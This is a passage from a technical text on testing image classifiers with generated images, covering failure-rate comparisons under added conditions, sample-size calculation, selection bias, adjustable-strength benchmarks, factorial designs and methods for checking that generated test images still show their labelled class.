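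Some of the 27 may not show a pizza, in which case the classifier was right to reject them. The other reason for discarding such seeds is that the classifier's agreement is an automatic check that the generator followed the request. But because the check relies on the classifier under test, it removes bad pictures and real failures together, and only a person can separate them. At the 9 cents per image that Weissl and colleagues paid, having one person check all 27 would have cost less than three dollars. Dividing the number of confirmed failures by the number of first draws that really show a pizza would then have estimated the failure rate on that generator's pizzas, which none of the 73 searches can do.

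## Measuring failure rates under conditions described in words

A tester can use a text-to-image model to measure whether a classifier fails more often under a condition described in words. The tester generates many pictures of a class, such as a fly, then many more with a condition added, such as "on a flower", and compares how often the classifier errs on each set. Because the pictures are not steered toward failures, the share of errors in each set is a failure rate for that generator's pictures. If the rate is higher with the condition added, the tester has a description of the problem that other people can check, whereas a search for single failures leaves the tester to guess why an image failed.

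### From failed images to a caption

Testers can write the conditions themselves, but then they test only what they have thought of. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) used a captioning model to generate them. They tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using images from the text-to-image model Imagen and captions from Flamingo.

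1. Imagen generates pictures from a plain prompt, "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The share that the classifier gets wrong is the baseline failure rate.
2. A program groups the failed pictures by the wrong label and by visual similarity. This step is optional and saves computation.
3. Flamingo describes the pictures in short sentences, for example that the background is blurred and that the fly is on a yellow flower.
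4. Imagen generates new pictures from the plain prompt plus this description, and the program measures the failure rate again.
5. If the rate has risen, the program tries each sentence separately and then drops adjectives from the best one, so that "it is on a yellow flower" becomes "it is on a flower".

The researchers counted only gross errors, where none of the classifier's top three labels was correct or in the same group as the correct label in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The table gives the failure rates for three classes and the rate of one particular error in each.

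| Class and added condition | Any failure: plain | Any failure: with condition | Particular error | Plain | With condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, green background | 0.11% | 0.64% | Snow leopard | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |
| Fly, on a flower | 0.48% | 4.11% | Bee | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish, in a net | 0.93% | 6.31% | Chainlink fence | 0.00047% | 1.73% |

Putting the fly on a flower made failures about nine times as common and the answer "bee" about 500 times as common. The second ratio is imprecise because the researchers stopped generating each set of pictures once 20 had been labeled "bee", which took 1.4 million pictures of plain flies and 2,800 of flies on flowers. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 270 to 920. The bee error accounts for only about a fifth of the extra failures.

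Wiles and colleagues think that the classifier treats a flower as a sign of a bee. They attribute the crayfish error instead to the picture containing both a crayfish and a net, which leaves the classifier unable to tell which is the main subject. Two vision transformers, both more accurate than this classifier, also mislabeled flies as bees more often when the flies were on flowers, but in only 0.023 and 0.0027 percent of the pictures.

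The automatic procedure can miss a worse condition than the one it finds. When the researchers wrote their own prompt for Persian cats walking in snow, the failure rate was 8.15 percent, nearly 13 times the rate with a green background. Imagen probably rarely adds snow to a picture of a Persian cat unless the prompt mentions it, so Flamingo had few snowy failures to describe.

A baseline rate also depends on the generator's mix of pictures. About 9 percent of Imagen's crayfish were blue, compared with an estimated one in 10,000 in nature. If a classifier does badly on blue crayfish, the measured failure rate for "crayfish" will be higher than the rate in ordinary use. The tester can correct for this by measuring blue and other crayfish separately and weighting the two rates by how common each kind is.

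### How many images a comparison needs

Let q₁ be the failure rate on plain pictures and q₂ the rate under the condition. A standard approximation for the number of images needed in each set is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₁ − q₂)².

The 1.96 limits to 5 percent the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of the stated size, which statisticians call 80 percent power. For the flies and the cats, this gives

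- 0.48% and 4.11%: n = 7.84 × 0.04419 / 0.001318 ≈ 263
- 0.11% and 0.64%: n = 7.84 × 0.007458 / 0.00002809 ≈ 2,080

At the speed Maryam and colleagues' benchmark reports for Stable Diffusion 1.5, generating both sets of fly images would take about 15 minutes, and both sets of cat images a little over two hours. The cat sets need more images because the classifier fails less often on cats. If both failure rates fall to a tenth of their value, the number of images needed, n, rises about tenfold.

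These figures are slightly optimistic. A set of 263 plain flies will contain only one or two failures on average, and the approximation is poor for such small counts, so a tester who uses an exact test should generate more images. The calculation also requires a rough estimate of the difference. The tester can get one from a small trial set, use it to choose n, and then generate new images for the comparison.

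Showing that an error has become more common takes far fewer images than measuring the increase. By the same formula, about 1,100 images in each set would usually be enough to show that the classifier mislabels flies as bees more often when they are on flowers. The researchers needed more than a million images of plain flies because they wanted to estimate how rare that error was without the flower.

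Generating more images will not correct for pictures that show the wrong object. Wiles and colleagues checked ten Imagen pictures for each of 200 classes and found that 1.45 percent showed something from the wrong WordNet group, which is three times the baseline failure rate for flies. The average may not apply to flies, since the pictures for one class, the porcupine, were consistently wrong. But failure rates well below 1 percent mean little until someone has looked at the failed pictures.

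### Scoring a caption on new images

A tester who tries many captions and reports the worst will overstate its failure rate. Suppose the classifier has a true failure rate of 1 percent under each of 20 conditions, and the tester generates 100 images for each. Any one condition has about an 8 percent chance of producing three or more failures. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

1 − 0.92²⁰ ≈ 81 percent.

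The tester will therefore usually find a condition that seems to fail at three times the true rate. If the tester generates another 100 images for that condition, the expected number of failures is one. The images used to choose a condition can't also be used to estimate its failure rate.

Wiles and colleagues use Imagen to generate new pictures for each caption, so the pictures that suggested the caption do not count towards its failure rate. Trying several captions and keeping the one with the highest rate brings back some of the selection bias, unless that caption is then tested on a further set of pictures. The researchers repeated the measurement ten times for two captions, this time counting only the classifier's top answer. On average, the classifier labelled 0.58 percent of flies on flowers as "bee" and 2.09 percent of crayfish in nets as "chainlink fence". Both rates rounded to zero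 for plain pictures of the same animals, so chance selection is not a plausible explanation for these two results.

Selecting individual images causes a stronger bias. The same researchers collected 12,332 generated pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so its failure rate on them is 100 percent by construction. A second ResNet-50, trained in the same way from a different random start, failed on 78 percent of them. Three classifiers that had also been trained on a larger dataset failed on 39 to 53 percent. These results show that other networks share many of the failures, but all the rates were measured on pictures chosen because the first ResNet-50 got them wrong.

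Later benchmarks select images the same way. ImageNet-D keeps generated images that several models misclassify. According to *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026), these images also lower the accuracy of a model that was not used to select them.

*SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on unusual scenes such as a laboratory with a toaster where the microscope should be. The test kept only cases that one of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had answered wrongly, and people then checked every case and repaired some. Average accuracy ranged from 17.8 to 31.3 percent. Five of the six models weren't used for filtering, so their low scores show that the cases are hard for more than one model. But the scores don't show how often such models fail on unusual scenes in general, because the filter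 removed the cases that Gemini answered correctly. To estimate that rate, a tester would have to score the models on every valid candidate, including those that were filtered out.

### Photographs from an image search

Wiles and colleagues also looked for the same faults in real photographs, using Google Image Search to find 30 for each of four queries. The number of flies misclassified as bees rose from zero for "fly" to two for "fly on flower". The number of crayfish misclassified as chainlink fences rose from zero for "crayfish" to four for "crayfish in net".

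Both changes are in the expected direction, but the samples are small. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least as large as two errors against zero would arise by chance about 49 percent of the time, and one at least as large as four against zero about 11 percent. Pooling the two comparisons gives six errors in 60 images against none in 60, for which the probability is about 3 percent. The evidence for the flies is stronger with another generator, DALL·E 2, where the number labelled "bee" rose from zero to nine with 30 images per prompt.

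A larger check gave mixed results. The researchers had found captions for 36 more pairs of classes. For each prompt, they downloaded the first 100 photographs from the search and tested five ResNet-50s on them. The expected error occurred for six pairs. For example, the models labelled robins in flight "hummingbird" 10.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.1 percent for robins in general. For the other 30 pairs, the error never occurred, with or without the condition.

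The researchers suggest that 100 photographs were too few to show those errors. That is reasonable for captions with generated failure rates below 1 percent, but eight of the 30 captions had rates above 5 percent on generated pictures. An error with a true rate of 5 percent has only a 0.6 percent chance of not appearing in 100 photographs. The highest rate was for a white envelope with a red dot, which the classifier called a ping-pong ball in 75 percent of generated pictures. Either the search returned photographs that did not match these captions, or the classifier makes those errors mainly on generated pictures.

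The classifier also fails more often on photographs than on generated images. The ResNet-50 failed on 8 percent of ImageNet's test photographs of flies, compared with 0.48 percent of Imagen's pictures of them. For Persian cats and crayfish, the rates on photographs were 16 and 18 percent. Wrong labels in ImageNet may explain some of these failures, but the researchers suspect that Imagen makes more typical pictures. Failure rates on Imagen's pictures are therefore poor estimates of how often the classifier will fail on photographs, even where the comparison between two conditions is sound.

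For the same reason, both sets in a comparison should come from the same generator. A tester who compared the 8 percent failure rate on ordinary photographs of flies with the 4.11 percent rate on generated images of flies on flowers would conclude that flowers halve the failure rate. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes a way to avoid this when the baseline consists of existing images. An image model redraws each ordinary picture without changing the right answer, so that the ordinary and altered pictures have the same source.

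### Conditions of adjustable strength

A prompt can specify snow but gives little control over how much. *CNS-Bench* adds a control for the strength of each of 14 changes to a picture. Six are weather or air conditions, such as snow, fog and sandstorms, and eight are styles, such as cartoons, tattoos and plush toys.

Each control is an adapter, a small set of weights that a program adds to those of Stable Diffusion 2.0. If θ is the model's original set of weights and a is the adapter, the program generates the picture with

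θ + s × a,

where s is the strength. At s = 0 the model is unchanged, and larger values should give more snow. The adapter stays off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, which largely fix the layout, so the same starting noise gives roughly the same scene at every strength. The developers trained a separate adapter for each change and each of 100 ImageNet classes. The 1,400 adapters took about 2,000 hours on graphics processors, and generating the pictures took another 350.

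The gradual change makes it possible to define a failure point for each picture. If x(s) is the picture at strength s and y is its class, the failure point is

min { s : f(x(s)) ≠ y },

the smallest strength at which the classifier f gets the picture wrong. Suppose it recognises a fox at strengths 0, 0.5 and 1 but not at 1.5. The recorded failure point is 1.5, although the answer may already have changed at 1.1, because the benchmark uses steps of 0.5. The definition also ignores any later recovery, so a classifier that gets the fox right again at strength 2 has the same failure point.

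The developers generated 50 scenes for each combination of class and change, at six strengths from 0 to 2.5, for a total of 420,000 pictures. After filtering, 192,168 remained. They tested more than 40 classifiers, and the table gives the accuracy of three, averaged over all 14 changes.

| Classifier | s = 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 93% | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
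| CLIP, large version | 88% | 88% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 83% |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 90% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% |

ConvNeXt outperforms CLIP up to strength 1.5, but CLIP does better from strength 2. ConvNeXt's average over all strengths is higher, 89 percent against 87, so a tester who looked only at the average would miss CLIP's advantage under severe changes. Rankings also changed with strength within single conditions. In the painting style, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than other architectures at low strength and more at high strength, but in the cartoon style the order stayed the same.

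The failure points show how abruptly a classifier fails. They were spread over many strengths for snow but were mostly around 1.5 for the cartoon style. The developers suggest that classifiers may switch to predicting "comic book", an ImageNet class. If so, many of these answers describe the picture reasonably well, and a tester might not want to count them as faults.

The strength s is a setting of the generator and does not measure how much snow the picture shows. People could clearly identify the change in 24 percent of the pictures at strength 1, 49 percent at 1.5, 76 percent at 2 and 84 percent at 2.5. High accuracy at strength 1 is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can handle light snow, since most of those pictures may show hardly any snow. The same strength can also produce a mild change for one condition and a severe change for another.

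### Filtering out pictures of the wrong class

At high strength, the adapter can destroy the object as well as change the scene. *CNS-Bench* therefore uses an automatic filter based on four scores. Two use CLIP to measure how well the picture matches descriptions of the class, one that mentions the change and one that doesn't. The other two use CLIP and another image model, DINOv2, to measure how closely the picture resembles its unaltered version. The filter removes a picture if at least two scores are too low.

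On pictures that people had labelled, this filter removed 88 percent of those that no longer showed the class and 12 percent of the good ones. A simpler filter, which used only CLIP's score for how well a picture matched the description, removed 90 percent of the bad pictures and 36 percent of the good ones. If 100 of 1,000 pictures were bad, the new filter would keep 792 good pictures and 12 bad ones, and the simpler filter would keep 576 good and 10 bad.

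The difference affects the measured drop in accuracy as well as the number of pictures. The simpler filter tended to remove good pictures that were hard to recognise, which made a ResNet-50 seem to lose less accuracy than it did on the pictures that people had approved.

In a final check of 300 filtered pictures, people found that three (1 percent) did not show the intended class. Mistakes this rare cannot explain a fall in accuracy from 91 to 72 percent, but they would be a serious problem in a comparison like the one for flies, where the baseline failure rate was only 0.48 percent.

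The filter may also favour some of the classifiers under test. The developers kept ImageNet-trained models out of it to avoid this bias, but they also evaluated CLIP and DINOv2 classifiers. Pictures that CLIP cannot match to their class are more likely to be missing from the benchmark, so CLIP's small loss of accuracy at high strength may be partly due to the filter. A tester could check this by comparing the classifiers on pictures selected only by people.

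### Generated weather and real weather

To compare the generated changes with real ones, the developers used OOD-CV, a collection of photographs of ten classes of object under unusual conditions. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training photographs, then tested it on OOD-CV's weather photographs and on pictures they had generated for the same ten classes.

Accuracy on the generated pictures stayed around 95 percent up to strength 1.5 and began to fall at 2, with fog lowering it the most. It remained higher than on the real photographs, where the classifier got 70.3 percent right in snow, 66.2 percent in rain and 62.5 percent in fog. The fog figure comes from only 24 photographs, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 43 to 79 percent.

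The developers attribute the gap to other difficulties in the photographs, such as noise, low image quality and partly hidden objects, and think the generated pictures isolate the effect of the weather better. They may be right, but generated pictures could also be easier to classify for reasons unrelated to weather, as Imagen's flies were. Testing the same classifier on clear-weather photographs of similar quality would help separate these explanations. If it classified 72 percent of those correctly, snow would account for only about two points of the loss, whereas a result of 95 percent would mean the generated snow was much too mild.

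### Varying several conditions at once

Some faults appear only when several conditions occur together. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) looked for such faults in pictures of minivans, varying the viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. These properties could be combined in 18,720 ways. The researchers used a covering array, a set of 1,230 combinations that included every set of values for any three of the five properties, and generated 16 pictures for each combination.

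One prompt the researchers found was "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". A vision transformer classified 300 of 1,000 such pictures as snowplows, although it recognised the minivan when only one property changed. They point out that snowplows are often orange and in snow, and that a rear view hides the plow. The pictures seem sound, because another classifier, ConvNeXt-B, made this mistake on only 1 percent of them.

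They also selected 16 real photographs that matched the description. ConvNeXt-B labeled six of them snowplows, and two older classifiers labeled eight that way. The sample is tiny, but the generated pictures seem to have greatly understated ConvNeXt-B's failure rate.

A factorial design measures such joint effects directly by testing every combination of a few conditions. Suppose a classifier has these failure rates on minivans:

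| | Road | Snowy forest |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1% | 3% |
| Orange | 2% | 30% |

A tester who starts with a white minivan on a road and changes one thing at a time finds that changing the color to orange adds 1 percentage point to the failure rate and adding snow adds 2. Adding these to the baseline of 1 percent predicts a 4 percent failure rate for an orange minivan in snow, but the true rate is 30 percent. Orange adds 1 point on the road and 27 in the snow, a difference statisticians call an interaction.

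Factorial designs also need fewer images than changing one condition at a time. Three conditions, each present or absent, give eight combinations, and 100 pictures of each make 800. A tester can then estimate each condition's effect by comparing the 400 pictures that have it with the 400 that don't. Changing one condition at a time would require 1,600 pictures for comparisons of the same size, with 400 for the baseline and 400 for each condition.

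*Seeing Is Not Addressing* (2026) tests vision-language models on 23,040 rendered images, which combine 8 shapes, 12 hues and 10 surface patterns with 24 variations of pose, lighting and background. Every value of one property occurs equally often with every combination of the others, so a model cannot use one property to predict another.

*VLTest* (2026) compares a model's answers on the original picture and text with its answers after the picture, the text, or both are changed. In one case, the model answered "yellow" when both had changed and "brown" otherwise. Checking confirmed 86 to 92 percent of the suspected failures when only the picture had changed, but only 75 to 83 percent when both had. Counting changed answers without checking them would therefore exaggerate failures from joint changes more than those from single changes.

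### Designed experiments with fewer combinations

The number of combinations doubles with each added two-valued condition. Sarkar (2026), in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, proposes the usual statistical remedy, a fractional factorial design, which tests a balanced selection of the combinations. The saving has a price. Suppose a classifier fails on 30 percent of orange minivans in snow, whatever the viewpoint, and never fails otherwise. A tester who uses half of the eight combinations might get these results:

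| Colour | Background | View | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Road | Front | 0% |
| White | Snowy forest | Rear | 0% |
| Orange | Road | Rear | 0% |
| Orange | Snowy forest | Front | 30% |

The average failure rate is 15 percent for front views and zero for rear views. Viewpoint seems to matter, although it has no effect, because in this design an effect of viewpoint looks the same as an interaction between colour and background. Sarkar describes the separate effects as unconfounded in an example with five conditions and eight combinations, but any plan of that size mixes some of them with interactions. Sixteen well-chosen combinations are enough to separate the five effects and all interactions between pairs, if interactions among three or more conditions are negligible.

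After the images have been classified, Sarkar uses analysis of variance to find out which conditions matter. For each condition, the program groups the images by its value and computes

F = variation between the groups' average losses / variation within the groups,

where the loss measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. An F near 1 means that the groups differ about as much as chance would make them.

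In one experiment, Sarkar trained a classifier to recognise simple shapes and planted two defects in the training images. Each shape could always be identified from its horizontal position, and only a few of 40 orientations were included. On 5,000 balanced test images, F was 45.9 for orientation and 2.1 for horizontal position. It was also 5.8 for size and 1.5 for vertical position, although neither was a planted defect. All four results were statistically significant. Size may have had an effect because small shapes are harder to recognise. A high F shows that the loss varies with a condition, but the tester still has to find out why.

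Adding training images aimed at the two planted defects raised accuracy from 49.9 to 79.0 percent, compared with 82.4 percent for the same number of images drawn at random from the full range. In this case, the diagnosis explained the failures but did not lead to better training data than random sampling.

Sarkar used programs that draw simple scenes from exact settings, and has not yet shown that the method works with diffusion models. In another experiment, when a drawing program changed an object's size along with its style, F for style rose from 2.4 to 7.1 and F for size fell from 11.4 to 3.6. The error was visible because the results could be compared with those from a correct version of the program, which a tester using a text-to-image model doesn't have. If asking for snow also makes the minivans smaller, the tester may blame the snow for failures caused by the smaller size.

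## Checking that a generated image still shows what its label says

Suppose a tester asks a generator for handwritten 9s and picks out three images that the classifier labels 4. The first is a clear 9. In the second, the loop is open, and anyone would read the digit as a 4. The third is a tangle of strokes that nobody would call a digit. Only the clear 9 is a failed test, because the classifier labeled the second image correctly and the third has no correct label.

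Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the labels the classifier is meant to handle. The tangle is invalid by this definition. The open digit is valid, but it has not preserved its label, because the tester requested a 9 and the image shows a 4. If the classifier had called it a 7, that would still have been a real mistake, but it would have been a mistake about a 4.

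Ordinary software often checks its own inputs. A square-root function, for example, can report an error when given a negative number. An image classifier returns a class for any picture of the right size. An animal classifier will label a car as an animal, so the tester has to check that each generated image is a valid input.

A crudely edited picture of a dog can look fake and still obviously show a dog. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) used three language models to sort the reasons vision-language models gave for rejecting 1,036 edited images. About 80 percent of the language models' verdicts cited unrealistic appearance alone, and only 18.6 percent mentioned changed content. A tester who discards every unrealistic picture may therefore discard many that still match their labels. Whether that matters depends on the classifier's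 purpose. Weissl and colleagues argue that cartoon-like images are questionable tests even when people can identify the object, which makes sense for a classifier that will only receive photographs.

### Why wrong labels collect among the failures

A small share of wrong labels among all the images can become a large share among the failures. Suppose that 2 percent of generated images don't show the requested class, that the classifier gives a different label to 90 percent of those, and that it errs on 3 percent of the rest. Out of 10,000 images,

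- 200 × 0.9 = 180 look like failures because the generator made the wrong picture
- 9,800 × 0.03 = 294 are real failures.

The generator's mistakes account for 180 of the 474 apparent failures, or 38 percent. This share grows as the classifier improves, because the number of real failures falls while the number of mislabeled images stays the same.

| Classifier's true error rate | Real failures | Wrong pictures counted as failures | Share that are the generator's mistakes | Measured failure rate |
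|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 980 | 180 | 16% | 11.6% |
| 3% | 294 | 180 | 38% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 98 | 180 | 65% | 2.8% |
| 0.3% | 29 | 180 | 86% | 2.1% |

The last column shows a further problem. A classifier with a 0.3 percent error rate makes a tenth as many errors as one with a 3 percent rate, but it appears to make nearly half as many.

The same thing happens with real photographs. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues had five experts review all 676 apparent mistakes of a strong ImageNet classifier. The experts overturned 298 (44 percent) because the classifier's answer was right or defensible or the original label was faulty. Of the 221 answers that no earlier model had given for the same image, they overturned 140. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) likewise found that raters accepted a significant fraction of apparent mistakes and could not decide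 about some others.

Steered tests are likely to have more wrong labels than sampled ones. A search that changes a 9 until the classifier classifies it as a 4 can end with an image that still shows a 9 or with one that actually shows a 4, and the classifier's confidence can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

### What people saw in the images from five tools

Riccio and Tonella measured how often this happens with five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz edit pixels directly, DeepXplore by changing the brightness or adding patches and DLFuzz by adding faint noise. SINVAD and Dunn et al.'s method alter values inside a generative model. DeepJanus converts a digit into a vector drawing, moves its control points and turns it back into pixels.

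Each tool produced 100 misclassified images from handwritten 5s, 100 from house numbers showing a 5, and 20 from pizzas, except DeepJanus, which could not draw pizzas. The researchers recruited 220 assessors online. Two assessors looked at each image and either named what it showed or said it showed nothing of the right kind. If they disagreed about whether an image was valid, the researchers dropped it.

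Each cell below gives three percentages: how many of the remaining images were valid, how many of those valid images kept their label, and roughly how many of all the tool's images passed every stage.

| Tool | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Pizzas |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore (pixels) | 81, 92, 69 | 77, 79, 41 | 90, 94, 85 |
| DLFuzz (pixels) | 100, 99, 98 | 96, 50, 35 | 100, 95, 95 |
| SINVAD (generative) | 100, 58, 56 | 90, 9, 6 | 60, 83, 25 |
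| Dunn and colleagues (generative) | 99, 54, 50 | 81, 46, 28 | 100, 100, 100 |
| DeepJanus (drawings) | 100, 93, 89 | 61, 9, 4 | – |

Almost all the handwritten digits made by the two generative tools were legible, but nearly half of the legible ones were no longer 5s. The problem was most extreme for SINVAD's house numbers, where people recognised 90 percent as house numbers but only 9 percent of those still showed a 5. A tester who checked only whether the images were recognisable would have approved nearly all of them.

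The researchers suggest that SINVAD did badly because it does not keep the values inside its generative model within the range seen in training, whereas the method of Dunn and his co-workers does. That method's score of 20 out of 20 on pizza images should be treated with some caution, because the true rate could still be as low as 83 percent and pizza is a single, easily recognised class. People had rejected far more of BigGAN's images in the 2020 experiments.

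The 50 percent for DLFuzz on house numbers is odd, because faint noise should not turn a 5 into another digit. These photographs are small and blurred and sometimes include neighbouring digits, so people may misread many of them even without noise. Ratings of the unedited seeds would have shown whether they do, but the study does not report any. Some of the other tools' losses on house numbers may have the same cause.

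### Reconstruction error

Checking every image by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. One common method is to train a variational autoencoder on the classifier's training images. The autoencoder reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a program can reject any test image whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold.

The validator SelfOracle sets its threshold by fitting a curve to the errors on the training images. The tester chooses a false-alarm rate, the share of valid images they are willing to reject. At a rate of 1 percent, 1 percent of the area under the curve lies above the threshold. Riccio and Tonella used 0.01 percent.

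The other validator, DAIV, comes from Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*. It also needs a collection of images that are certainly invalid, such as pictures of clothes for a digit classifier. A program tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F-measure,

F = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of accepted images that are digits and R is the share of digits accepted. Take 100 digits and 100 pictures of clothes. A threshold that accepts 95 digits and 5 clothes has P = R = 0.95, so F = 0.95. A looser one that accepts 99 digits and 20 clothes has P = 0.83 and R = 0.99, so F = 0.90, and the program prefers the stricter threshold. DAIV reached 0.99 on this task. But separating digits from shirts is much easier than separating a legible 9 from a spoiled one, which is what the tester needs.

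Dola and colleagues applied the method to tests that DeepXplore, DLFuzz and a third pixel-editing tool, DeepConcolic, generated for eight classifiers of handwritten digits and house numbers. The method rejected 42 percent of the tests on average and every test from DeepConcolic.

They also examined neuron coverage, which many such tools try to maximise. This score is the share of the network's neurons whose output exceeds some level on at least one test, and it is modelled on code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. In one digit classifier with 52 neurons, 100 valid tests from DeepXplore activated 36 neurons, a coverage of 0.692. Adding 100 invalid tests raised the count to 42, or 0.808. Across all the tools, classifiers and four versions of the score, invalid tests covered at least as much as valid ones in 72 percent of comparisons. A tool that maximises coverage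 can therefore get a high score by making images unlike anything the classifier was built for.

"Invalid" here means that the autoencoder rejected an image as unlike the training data, and people often disagree. For three of the four digit classifiers, the autoencoder rejected 36 to 46 percent of DLFuzz's images. Another generative model, PixelCNN++, rejected all of them. Riccio and Tonella's assessors agreed on 99 of DLFuzz's 100 digits and accepted all 99 as valid. The original digits have a completely black background, so faint grey noise makes an image unlike the training data without making it harder to read. The 42 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many of these tests people would reject.

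Riccio and Tonella report that the two validators, SelfOracle and DAIV, accepted 84 percent of the images and agreed with people 78 percent of the time, but their detailed counts are less encouraging. The human assessors agreed with each other on 914 images and judged 819 of them valid. SelfOracle gave the same verdict as the assessors on 741 images and DAIV on 643, both fewer than the 819 that a program accepting every image would have matched.

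The validators did even worse on generated tests. People judged 26 images from the two generative tools invalid, but neither validator rejected any of them. The generator and the autoencoder had learned from the same kind of data, so even an incoherent picture contained familiar edges and textures that the autoencoder could rebuild. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image from every tool.

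Reconstruction error also doesn't measure whether an image still matches its label. A 9 that has turned into a well-drawn 4 looks just like the training data, so it passes the check.

Some researchers build the autoencoder into the search instead of filtering afterwards. Dola and colleagues added its score to DeepXplore's objective and got more than five times as many valid digit tests, though the same autoencoder decided which tests were valid. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, place a generative model in front of the classifier, so the search can try only images the model can produce. Any generated test already has this restriction, which guards against invalid images only as far as the generator is accurate.

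### Several measurements and a person for the doubtful cases

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) combines 13 measures of how much an altered image differs from its original. A small classifier learns from images that people have judged valid or invalid. When its confidence is below a set level, a person judges the image, and the classifier retrains on these judgments.

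They tried this on photographs of power lines to which a diffusion model had added rain, fog or snow. People had to judge 19.5 percent of the images to get 96 percent of all verdicts right, and 43 percent of the images to get 99 percent right. On small CIFAR-10 pictures, they had to judge 48.8 percent of the images to reach 96 percent accuracy and 82.1 percent to reach 99 percent.

These accuracies include people's verdicts, which count as correct by definition. In the last case, the program decided only 17.9 percent of the images. If 1 percent of all verdicts were wrong, the program was wrong on 1/17.9, or about 5.6 percent, of the images it decided. The method also needs an original image for comparison, so it suits perturbation tests and steered images with a known starting point, but not images sampled from scratch.

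### Comparing the picture with words

Another check is to use CLIP to score how well the image matches a description such as "a photo of a fly". Unlike reconstruction error, this score depends on the requested class, so it can detect some images that no longer match their label.

The main fault of the CLIP score is that it favors typical pictures. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) found that generated CIFAR-10 images with high CLIP scores resembled the uniform part of each class more than the varied part. Filtering by the score therefore tends to remove unusual views, which are often the ones a tester wants, and *CNS-Bench* found that the measured loss of accuracy shrank for that reason. A high score is also weak evidence of quality. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024), generated images scored at least as high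 as real photographs but were worse for training.

Testers can instead ask a vision-language model about the picture. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that such answers follow human judgement better than CLIP scores do, especially for complicated scenes. How closely the answers match people's depends on how the tester asks. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a full protocol agreed with the majority of three people on 95.3 percent of 365 pass-or-fail questions. On 117 questions that depend on finding particular evidence in the picture, a model that was simply asked for the answer agreed with people only 68.4 percent of the time.

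In *ImagenWorld* (2026), these models also missed visual defects that people consistently noticed, even though their ratings of whether a picture fit its prompt agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with each other. They may therefore pass a picture of an object too distorted for people to identify with confidence.

Automatic checks also go out of date. *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 generated images that an older checking program had rejected, and it judged 190 of them correct. An outdated checker can make a good generator look bad and remove many usable test images.

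Even a good filter may leave too many wrong labels. In *VLTest*, the expected answer was still correct for 86.5 percent of the altered pictures before filtering and for 95.4 percent of those that passed the image filter. If a classifier erred on 3 percent of the correctly labeled pictures and gave an answer different from the label on 90 percent of the mislabeled ones, this filter would cut the share of reported failures caused by wrong labels from 82 percent to 59 percent.

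### A second classifier as the filter

A tester can also run a second classifier on the generated images and keep only those in which it recognises the requested class. This removes many images that don't match their labels, but also every correctly labelled image that both classifiers get wrong.

Classifiers often share failures, as Wiles and colleagues found with the retrained ResNet-50. Suppose that a second classifier also fails on 78 percent of the 294 real failures in the earlier example, and rejects 90 percent of the 180 wrong pictures. The list shrinks to 65 real failures and 18 wrong pictures. Wrong pictures now make up 22 percent of the list instead of 38, but the measured failure rate has dropped from 4.7 percent to about 0.8, below the true rate of 3 percent.

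The filter is circular because it uses one network to decide which images may count against a similar network. It removes the failures typical of all such networks and keeps only those peculiar to the classifier under test. A more accurate filter helps less than one might expect. Vasudevan and colleagues cite evidence that the mistakes of a more accurate ImageNet model are usually a subset of those of a less accurate one. They also cite studies in which models trained on larger and more varied data made more diverse mistakes, so a filter trained on different data should share fewer of the classifier's mistakes.

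Some tools also use the classifier under test as part of the filter. Merabishvili and colleagues required the classifier to recognise the starting image confidently, but people still rejected up to 14 of every 25 handwritten digits that passed.

### Oracles that need no label

Two other methods avoid asking what the image shows. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, the paper on LATTE, uses both.

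The simpler one looks for a changed prediction. If x is the starting image and x′ the altered one, a test counts when

f(x′) ≠ f(x).

If x and x′ show the same single class but the classifier gives different answers, at least one answer must be wrong, and the tester doesn't need to know the class to conclude this. If the alteration changed the class, a changed answer may be correct. The LATTE paper acknowledges this and treats a changed prediction as a sign of instability, not as a proven error. It uses another network, DINOv2, to measure how far each image has moved from its seed. On handwritten digits, this distance rose from about 0.11 to 0.29 as the step grew from 30% to 50% of the way towards another class. But measuring distance doesn't confirm that the label still holds, because a small alteration, such as opening the loop of a 9, can change the digit while altering few pixels.

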